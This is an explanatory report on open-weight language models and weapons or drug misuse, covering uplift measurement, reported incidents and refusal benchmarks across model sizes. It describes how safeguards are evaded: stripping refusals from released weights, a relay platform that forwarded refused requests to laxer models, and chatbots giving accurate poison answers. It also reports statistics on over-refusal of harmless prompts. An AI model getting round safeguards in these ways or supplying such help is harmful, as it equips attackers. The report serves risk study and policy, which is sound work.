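# Misuse of open-weight language models for help with weapons and drug synthesis, and why smaller models are not exempt

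## What are open-weight models, and what counts as help with a weapon or a drug?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. What the model has learned, whether about chemistry or contract law, is stored in these numbers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A few people want help with a chemical or biological weapon, an explosive or an illegal drug, and a model they can run without being monitored may appeal to them. Researchers have only begun to measure how much such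 a model would help, and whether a small one helps less than a large one.

Open-weight is a narrower term than open source, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, sets out a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. Publishing the weights is the step that matters for misuse, because a licence restrains only people who intend to follow it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA release, in March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

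### What a developer gives up

With a hosted model, the user types into a website or an app and the model runs on the company's computers. The company can log what people ask, filter requests and answers, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also repair or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of such a model, which will stop many casual users, but copies on private disks remain.

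A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, but people can undo it, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of altered copies in circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can alter a model once, and many people without that skill can then download and run the result.

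The contrast with hosted models is less sharp in practice. Users also get around hosted models' refusals through prompting, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which may know what is running on its machines even though the original developer does not. The loss of oversight is complete only when the model runs on the user's own computer. This privacy is also a large part of the appeal for honest users, such as a clinic that does not want to send patient records to a third party.

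### What "small" means

In this report, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which in practice means some tens of billions of parameters at most. A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed, so the parameter count largely determines the hardware needed. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common format, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes plus some working space. Most consumer graphics cards have between 8 and 32 gigabytes. The model gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, is therefore small. The larger gpt-oss model is not, because it needs roughly 60 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and a model with a trillion parameters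 needs about 500.

The size limit for running a model on a personal computer is not strict. A user willing to wait longer for each answer can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, and anyone with a credit card can rent a bigger machine. Still, Tse and colleagues reasonably say that the largest open-weight models mainly serve well-resourced actors, since running and altering them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

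*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. It treats size, measured by parameter count, as a usable but no longer perfect proxy for capability.

### Help compared with what?

A model may print an alarming paragraph that its reader could have found in ten minutes with a search engine. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift: what a person can do with the model beyond what the same person could do with public sources alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

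U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people with ordinary tools only)

If 10 percent of the unaided group complete a task and 20 percent of the aided group do, U is 2. If nobody in the unaided group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio needs to be reported with the raw figures, because a rise from one success in a thousand to two gives the same U as a rise from 30 percent to 60. The size of the groups also matters, since an unaided group of twenty people with no successes may just have been too small to produce one. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything.

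Much safety testing does not make this comparison. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model, and they commonly stop when the harmful text appears, without learning whether a user could have acted on it or done as much without it. A real trial of weapon-making would be dangerous and might breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, researchers use harmless stand-in tasks such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. It is uncertain how well success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon.

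Uplift describes a model's effect on a person. The matching term for decisions about publishing a model is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that of the models and sources already available. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model of a given capability poses, whatever else is available. Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known case for assessing marginal risk. They observe that an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet, and a study that doesn't compare the two cannot show that the release increased the risk. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against a six-step framework and found six of the analyses incomplete.

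However, the baseline changes as developers release more models. Once one developer has published a capable model, the next equally capable model adds almost no risk, though the danger has not fallen. Small increases can also look tolerable one at a time, but if ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the release before, together they multiply it by about 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" problem and concluded that a company or regulator must first set a tolerable level of risk and measure against that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists uplift studies together with thresholds for unacceptable risk.

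Some companies have tried to set the baseline at a particular year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from an industry consortium, Anthropic's policy as of May 2025 compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI's used the tools available in 2021. The brief notes that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the surrounding risks change. The choice of which models to include in the baseline also matters. A hosted model may have the same knowledge as a proposed open release, but if its filters block the relevant requests, an attacker cannot readily get that knowledge from it. Including the hosted model in the baseline would make the open release look safer than it is.

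### Three things that tests measure

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from tests on models alone. These tests measure three quantities, which news reports often treat as the same thing.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Hazardous knowledge is the information a model contains that is relevant to making a weapon, and testers usually estimate it with harmless proxy questions. Actionability is how far an answer is correct, complete and specific enough for someone to carry out, which only an expert grader can judge. The Frontier Model Forum's classification of biological safety tests similarly separates knowledge tests, safeguard tests and controlled studies of what people can do.

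An invented example shows why no single figure will do. Suppose that testers put the same 100 harmful requests to three models.

| Model | Compliance rate | Knowledge test score | Share of its answers that are actionable | Actionable answers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 2% | about 2 |
| B | 5% | 80% | 60% | 3 |
| C | 90% | 65% | 50% | 45 |

Model A looks worst on compliance, but it knows little (guessing alone scores 25 percent on four-choice questions) and most of what it writes is useless. Model B looks safest on compliance, but if its weights are public and someone removes its refusals without harming its abilities, it will give about 60 actionable answers instead of 3. Model C produces the most usable text of the three as released, but if a search engine would have turned up the same information as all 45 of its good answers within an hour, its uplift is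 close to zero. The averages also don't show which requests the models answered. One sound answer to a question that had stopped a capable person may matter more than forty answers to questions that hadn't stopped anyone.

For open-weight models, the compliance rate is the least stable of the three figures because it describes the copy the developer released, not the copies others have altered. It still has some value because many users will never look for an altered copy.

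### What stands in the way of a weapon or a drug

A person with correct instructions still has to make the weapon or drug. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that novices would struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The procedures are difficult partly because they require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The Frontier Model Forum divides the making of a biological threat into six stages, from the first idea through design, acquisition and building to release and the amplification of its effects. A chatbot's advice is unlikely to be equally useful at each stage.

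The obstacles differ considerably between kinds of weapon, and even more between weapons and drugs. The comparison below is rough, and every row includes easier and harder cases.

| | Knowledge | Materials | Hands-on skill | Scale | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialist, scattered over a large literature | Restricted agents, laboratory equipment | Very high | Small amounts may suffice if the agent is contagious | Hard for most agents |
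| Chemical weapons | Specialist, though public in outline | Treaties and export rules restrict key chemicals | High, with grave danger to the maker | Large for mass casualties | Hard |
| Explosives | Widely available | Many states restrict or monitor sales | Moderate, with frequent accidents | One small device can kill | The attacker must get it to the target |
| Illegal drugs | Varies by drug; much of it circulates in the trade | Restricted chemicals, which an illicit trade also supplies | Moderate, and improves with practice | A small batch already has value | Buyers want the product |

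A model that explains a subject well removes one of several obstacles, the lack of knowledge, and for explosives that obstacle may already have been low. Lack of knowledge is a larger obstacle for biological weapons, which helps explain why developers have tested models for biological risk more than for any other risk in this group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention.

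Making a drug may require less reliable help than making a mass-casualty weapon. The weapon requires a chain of stages to go right, and a failure at any stage may use up scarce material or attract the police. If there are six stages and a model's advice gives a novice a 70 percent chance of success at each, the novice completes all six about 12 percent of the time. A drug maker can work in small batches, throw away a bad one and try again. With only a 20 percent chance per batch, ten batches give an 89 percent chance of at least one success, even if the maker learns nothing between attempts. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes independent attempts, but the contrast does not depend on the exact values. A less capable model might therefore provide help that is too unreliable for a weapons project but good enough for small, repeated batches of a drug.

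The uplift may still be small. Some people in the drug trade already know the work and will teach it, and where they do, a model adds little to what a determined newcomer could find out. A model may matter more to someone without such contacts. Bad advice is also dangerous, because a person who follows wrong instructions for a drug or an explosive can start a fire, poison a customer or lose a hand. A grader who scores actionability would mark those instructions as worthless, and none of the three measures would include the injury.

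## What cases of misuse have been reported?

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an open-weight model to make a chemical or biological weapon or an explosive. Most reported cases that identify a model involve a hosted chatbot, usually ChatGPT. However, public reports reveal little about what people do on private computers, and the main incident count described below does not cover drugs.

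The evidence varies widely in strength. A court or police file can establish who used which model and what they did next. A developer's logs show what a user typed, but rarely what happened afterwards. A researcher's test shows what a model will write when asked, but involves no misuse. News stories often don't distinguish between these kinds of evidence.

### Police and court cases

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) recounts that he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A British court convicted him of treason. The chatbot's role is well documented, but Chail had a ready-made weapon and didn't need technical help.

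Finnish court records describe a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack. In this case too, anybody can buy the weapon. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* takes the case from a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

A case reported in November 2026 comes closer to weapon-making. Police raided the apartment of a "doomsday prepper", forcing the evacuation of 80 properties. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) connects the man's bomb to the chatbot, but its headline is only a question and does not establish what ChatGPT contributed or whether he could have managed without it.

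The evidence for organised groups is more indirect. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and explosive design. Encouraging followers to use AI does not show that they used it successfully. The New York Times reported one concrete use, in which Boko Haram members asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping and then rode them in an attack. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much.

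A report that names a model may not show whether anyone ran it locally. In *AI has already fallen into the wrong hands*, Sood (2026) reports that terrorist groups have misused popular AI tools despite their safeguards, and the story's tags include DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also runs a free chatbot on its own servers. A plotter who used DeepSeek may have used that chatbot and left as full a log as a ChatGPT user would.

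Small Wars Journal reports a marked rise during 2025 in plotters using freely available AI products. Some rise was to be expected, because the public was switching from search engines to chatbots, and attackers would have done the same even if chatbots gave them nothing new. Another GNET article reviewed the planning cases then public and found none in which AI had supplied a capability that was hard to get by other means. The article also describes at least two of its three cases as doubtful examples of terrorism.

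### What the incident tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a tracker of such incidents. As of July 2026, it listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant", according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

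These totals cover mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so some of the attackers may have had no political aim. Linking a death to a chatbot is also much weaker than showing that the chatbot caused it. If a man asks a chatbot to help plan his route and then kills ten people with a gun he already owned, the total may rise by ten even though the chatbot contributed little.

The announcement does not give the number of cases that involved an open-weight model, or the number that involved chemical or biological means. Some of the 11 tools may well have been open-weight models, but the published figures neither confirm this nor rule it out.

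In a later report, published in October 2026, the same organisation tested more than 130 models, including copies of open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the organisation said it had found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This appears to conflict with a tracker that lists more than 30 cases. Most likely, the statement refers to the altered copies, which were the report's main concern, and the tracker's cases mostly involve ordinary chatbots. CBS News does not say whether this is so, which model the extremist chatbot runs on, or what its users did with it.

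In the same month, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which likewise treats the first major case as still to come. The paper makes nine predictions about how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might happen.

### What developers have seen in their own logs

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons the previous summer. Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Pearl's summary of the story, ChatGPT answered patiently and at a level suited to a high-school student. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. It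 banned the users without notifying the authorities, and said it refers such queries to the police when it considers the danger credible.

The story is good evidence that safeguards failed, but weaker evidence of uplift. The reviewers checked the answers for accuracy and helpfulness, but Pearl mentions no comparison with search engine results. People ask about poisons for many reasons, including crime fiction, worry about a pet and thoughts of suicide. A few hundred alarming users are also a very small share of the hundreds of millions ChatGPT had, and the account contains no evidence that any of them tried to make anything.

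Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its hosted model, Claude, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of the cases, working scientists, whose names Anthropic withheld, used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying that it could not assert that the scientists intended harm or show that anyone would ever use the capability for a weapon.

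*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the company then found a connection to a military research institute. In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on an influenza virus. The work was at an early stage and could also have been used to identify dangerous natural strains.

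These scientists had training, and probably colleagues and laboratories, so they already had much of the tacit knowledge that the novices in most discussions of AI and weapons lack. The influenza researcher used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and write. Such help saves an expert time and might matter more to a weapons programme than a recipe would, but it is hard to classify as misuse when the same work has peaceful purposes.

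Two details in Singh's account bear on open-weight models. Anthropic's filters blocked the influenza researcher from using its most capable models, but the researcher carried on with weaker ones, so a model need not be the best available for a specialist to find it worth sending thousands of messages. The grant application had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Singh does not name those models, and they may or may not have been open-weight. Claude's refusal did not end the attempt, and Anthropic could not follow the request to the next model. The company banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned with new identities.

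Anthropic also reported attempts to write software for conventional weapons, including firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* counts three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and infers from context that the Yemeni users were Houthi militia members. These users wanted engineering software, and a state's weapons engineers have very different needs from someone planning an attack alone.

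These reports do not give a rate of misuse. Anthropic selected the cases it considered most notable and novel, and each company has its own rules about what to investigate and publish. Comparing Anthropic's five biological cases with OpenAI's hundreds of worrying conversations therefore does not show whether one company's model attracts more dangerous users.

### Tests that look like cases

Headlines about chatbots that "plan attacks" often describe tests. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) reported in November 2026 that federal investigators had posed as ordinary users in a test and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. All four are hosted chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate report that mentions the Finnish case also includes a test, in which researchers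 posed as teenagers.

Researchers have obtained similar results with open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous material on subjects including biological weapons, chemical weapons and an illegal drug. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated weapons-development tasks and found them less capable than the leading hosted models, but often still capable enough to cause concern. These tests help show what a malicious user could obtain, but they are not cases of misuse and cannot show how many malicious users there are.

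Drug cases need to be considered separately, as the Mindgard result shows. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker covers terrorism, extremism and mass violence, so it would leave out a person who made drugs with a model's help. Such a case would be more likely to surface in a criminal trial or a drug agency's report on a raided laboratory. Even then, the model might go unmentioned, because prosecutors can usually use the substance, equipment and money to prove that someone made a drug, and have little need to establish where the instructions came from. The lack of drug cases in a terrorism database is therefore not evidence that drug makers avoid these models.

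### Why locally run models leave few traces

Misuse of a hosted model can become public after the company logs the conversation, a filter or an employee flags it, someone investigates, and the company decides to tell the police or the public. Sometimes the police already have a suspect and ask the company for the records. CBS News attributes Anthropic's discovery of its biological cases partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees.

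None of these steps happens when a model runs on the user's own computer. The user needs no account and pays nobody. The download looks like millions of others, and the computer can stay offline afterward. Renting a machine from a cloud company leaves payment records and perhaps other traces, but a small model makes the rental unnecessary.

Some evidence may remain on the device. A model takes up several gigabytes or more, and some programs save conversations by default. To find it, the police must seize the device, get past any encryption and think to look for a model. The model file alone proves little, since a student or a programmer may have the same one. Without the conversations, the police may be unable to tell whether the owner asked about explosives.

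A plotter who uses a model still has to obtain materials, find somewhere to work and perhaps confide in someone, and any of these can attract attention as easily as before. The police may therefore stop a plot, or investigate an attack, without discovering that a model was involved.

The record of reported misuse is skewed towards hosted models. Writing about cybercrime, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. A high share of hosted chatbots among known cases would therefore reflect both which models are monitored and which ones attackers prefer.

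A small calculation shows how little an empty record can prove. Suppose that five people have really used a locally run model in a weapons plot, and that each case has a 10 percent chance of becoming public with the model's role known. Each case then has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden. If the cases are independent, the chance that all five stay hidden is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. Under these invented assumptions, the public would more likely than not see no cases at all. With 20 real cases the chance of seeing none falls to 12 percent, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5 percent. Better detection makes a large difference. If each case had a 50 percent chance of coming to light, all five would stay hidden only about 3 percent of the time.

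With the same numbers, someone who initially thought five cases and no cases were equally likely, and then found no reports, should still give five cases a probability of about 37 percent (0.59 divided by 1.59). The lack of reports is some evidence that there were no cases, but not strong evidence.

Assuming that each case is detected independently may also make the record look more informative than it is. If investigators do not know to look for local models, they will miss all five cases for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that they look. If they do, they find each case with a probability of 20 percent, and if they don't, they find none. The average chance of detecting a case is still 10 percent, but the chance of an empty record rises from 59 to 66 percent.

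The lack of reports is more informative about large attacks than about small or failed ones. A chemical or biological attack that killed many people would prompt a long investigation, and specialists would probably examine every device the attackers had owned. Failed attempts, abandoned plans and small explosions receive less attention, so the record could be missing many of them.

### Would terrorists want these tools?

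Reported cases cannot show how common local misuse is, so researchers also argue from what they know about terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues, who work on protective security at Coventry University, expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They start with affordances, the things a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its designer intended them. They then use two earlier lists of features that make a technology attractive to violent groups, such as low cost, reliability, availability and ease of use. They acknowledge that nobody has tested either list empirically.

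Glazzard and colleagues judge that language models clearly speed up propaganda and research on targets, but that most of that research was already possible with a laptop and a search engine. Model output also includes invented facts, a serious fault in a source of technical instructions. They argue that chemical, biological and radiological attacks are so rare largely because the weapons are difficult to make and deploy. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

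They also point to earlier wrong predictions. Political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyberattacks, while actual terrorists were finding new ways to use knives and vehicles. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) fits this pattern. It records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and reports that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods.

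Adam Hadley, who founded and runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then an open-weight model without its refusals, running on private hardware, is close to ideal for them. He adds that arrests and trials lag behind events by months or years. He also argues that someone radicalising alone may gain from many small corrections and encouragements over a long conversation, rather than from a single decisive answer that turns a harmless person into a bomber.

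His reply is strongest on surveillance. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that fear of being watched may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI, and a local model largely removes that reason. They also argue from the lack of demonstrated use, but that argument is weaker for local models because their use is so hard to observe.

Hadley's argument is weaker on reliability and cost. He has in mind a copy of a leading model, but he concedes that the largest open-weight models are too big to run on home hardware. Small models are cheap and simple to run, but they generally know less and make more mistakes. He also warns that someone could offer a large altered model as an online service, but its users would again depend on an operator who might keep logs. Even if such a tool would suit terrorists well, that doesn't show that any of them have used it, and they would still need materials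 and practical skill.

Other analysts take positions between these. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely on commercial and open-source tools and that the effects will accumulate gradually. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that open models will drive many of the risks that don't threaten humanity's survival, because these models are effective and free, though less powerful than the best hosted models.

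Hadley and the sceptics disagree largely about the future, and police forces could collect evidence that would help to resolve this. If Hadley is right, investigators should begin to find local models on the devices of people arrested for planning attacks, with conversations that go beyond what a search engine offers, whereas the sceptics would expect mostly ordinary searches and routine questions to hosted chatbots. To show either pattern, investigators would need to check routinely for local models and publish what they found, including the number of devices that had none.

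## Do smaller models hand over dangerous content more easily?

A model's parameter count doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse a dangerous request. The smallest models in some families refuse almost nothing. But one family of models small enough to run on a home computer was among the most likely to refuse in a recent test, and one of the most capable open-weight models refused nothing in another. How a developer trains a model after it has learned to predict text seems to matter more than its size.

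Smaller models may refuse fewer harmful requests. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, and many harmful requests come with an innocent reason or no reason at all. A model that understands less will probably miss more of them. Developers may also put less effort into the safety of a model they consider too weak to matter. But larger models are better at following instructions and may be better at finding a legitimate reading of a harmful request, which could make them comply more often. Only tests can show which effect is stronger.

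### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit that keeps the tracker of AI-assisted attacks, published the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives the main results of the pilot run. The testers questioned 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranging from 7 billion parameters to large flagship models. They asked each question on its own, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. They framed the requests in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim that the user was a researcher. They graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 92 per model.

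The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the opening lines would have counted 72 percent as refusals. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

A model without refusal training complies with most requests, whatever its size. The two altered models of this kind in the pilot complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, which slightly lowers the average refusal rate. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused outright about 61 percent of the time.

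Models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful aim and 42 percent of those that mentioned research, although the technical content was the same. A model can therefore look strict or lax depending on the mix of wordings in a test, so comparing a small model with a large one is fair only if both receive the same mix. Refusals also varied by subject, with models refusing around 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

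Unlike much red-teaming, which has no baseline, this test compared the models' answers with the results of a web search. For each prompt, software ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time. The testers then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. Nine gave at least one answer that the testers judged technically accurate and actionable.

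"At least once" is a low bar, and it gets lower as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that a model exceeds the baseline on 2 percent of prompts and receives 30 of them. The chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45

or 45 percent. The result also depends on the quality of the search, because an answer that goes beyond what the software found may still be public. And nobody tried to use the answers, so what Tech Against Terrorism calls uplift is a difference between two texts, not in what people can do.

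The pilot was in English only and covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list (151 according to the press release). The organisation calls its figures a floor because real users can ask again after a refusal. That is reasonable for compliance, but the practical danger is not necessarily higher than the figures suggest. With 92 responses per model, a compliance rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little. The organisation designed, funded and ran the test itself, and is offering to help developers build its list into their own testing. The results would be more convincing if an independent group replicated them.

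The press release does not break the results down by size, but one of the two safest-ranked model families was small. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest. Falcon3 is a family of small open-weight models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Its largest model has 10 billion parameters, few enough to run on most consumer graphics cards, yet Falcon3 ranked above flagship open-weight models many times larger.

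### Models of the same size

Falcon3 also did well in a separate test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 21 open-weight models for both unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Five of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and results on the same benchmark, OR-Bench, so the models in the table are nearly the same size.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
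|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Harmful compliance ranges from zero to almost 30 percent among models of nearly the same size. The Qwen and DeepSeek models are especially useful to compare because they have about the same number of parameters and share much of their early training. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and it started from a close relative of the Qwen model in the table. The two models differ in their later training and in how often they comply with harmful requests.

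A model that refuses often can still be unsafe. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03).

These are general safety benchmarks, with much material on hate speech and social groups, so the percentages do not carry over to weapons or drugs. Two other AI models graded the answers and often disagreed about which were harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behavior is more stable within a family of models than between families. Their figures fit that conclusion, but they compared only a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the difference in harmful compliance between the two families was not statistically significant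 (p = 0.14). The spread in the table is stronger evidence than the claim about families.

### What happens as models in a family grow

The ideal test of whether size matters would compare models that differ only in size. Nobody publishes such a set, but models of different sizes from one developer come closer than models from different companies. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,128 harmful requests balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity.

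They scored each model on ten measures, most of them graded by GPT-4o. Four of these form a risk score, covering such things as the absence of a refusal and the practicality of the answer. The other six form an awareness score, covering such things as whether the model identified the user's harmful intent. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

overall safety = 0.5 × (1 − risk + awareness)

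The table gives rounded results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the three model families with more than one size. A higher score means a safer model.

| Parameters | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37 | – | – |
| 1.5–1.7 billion | 54 | 34 | – |
| 4 billion | 65 | – | – |
| 7–8 billion | 67 | 38 and 40 | 35 |
| 14 billion | 71 | 42 | – |
| 30–32 billion | 76 and 70 | 42 | 40 |
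| 70 billion | – | 42 | – |
| 235 billion | 54 | – | – |
| 671 billion | – | 51 | – |

The Qwen3 column best supports the idea that small models are laxer. The smallest model gave no explicit refusal to 99 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 30 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model. However, most of the improvement in the overall score comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. All of these models are small by the definition used here, so the steepest change occurs among models that a size threshold would treat as a single group.

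The trend then reverses with the 235-billion-parameter model, which scored 54, the same as the model with 1.7 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which the large model often treated a malicious goal as if it had a legitimate scientific or theoretical basis. It recognised harmful intent in 71 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model. The explanation is plausible, but the reversal appears in only one model, and some difference in its training could have caused it.

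DeepSeek's scores barely change between 14 and 70 billion parameters. The score jumps to 51 for the full R1, but this is hard to interpret because the smaller versions are distilled copies built on other companies' models. LG's EXAONE gained only four points when its size quadrupled.

Differences between developers are larger than most of these changes. Models with around 30 billion parameters have scores from 40 to 76. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek's full R1, which is almost 170 times its size.

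The Qwen3 models can also answer with their written reasoning switched off, so Gao and colleagues could change a model's behaviour without changing its size. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models' answers riskier and the mid-sized models' answers safer. A small model's compliance rate may therefore depend on a setting that the user controls.

The "not explicit refusal" measure needs particular care because it relies on a fixed list of refusal phrases, so a model that steers the user towards something harmless without apologising counts as not having refused. On this measure alone, Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model and the smallest model look almost equally dangerous. The Qwen3 model gave no explicit refusal to 95 percent of requests, but its answers scored only 29 out of 100 for risk, against 65 for the smallest model.

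### Large models that comply

Large models can also fail to refuse dangerous requests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight flagship from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

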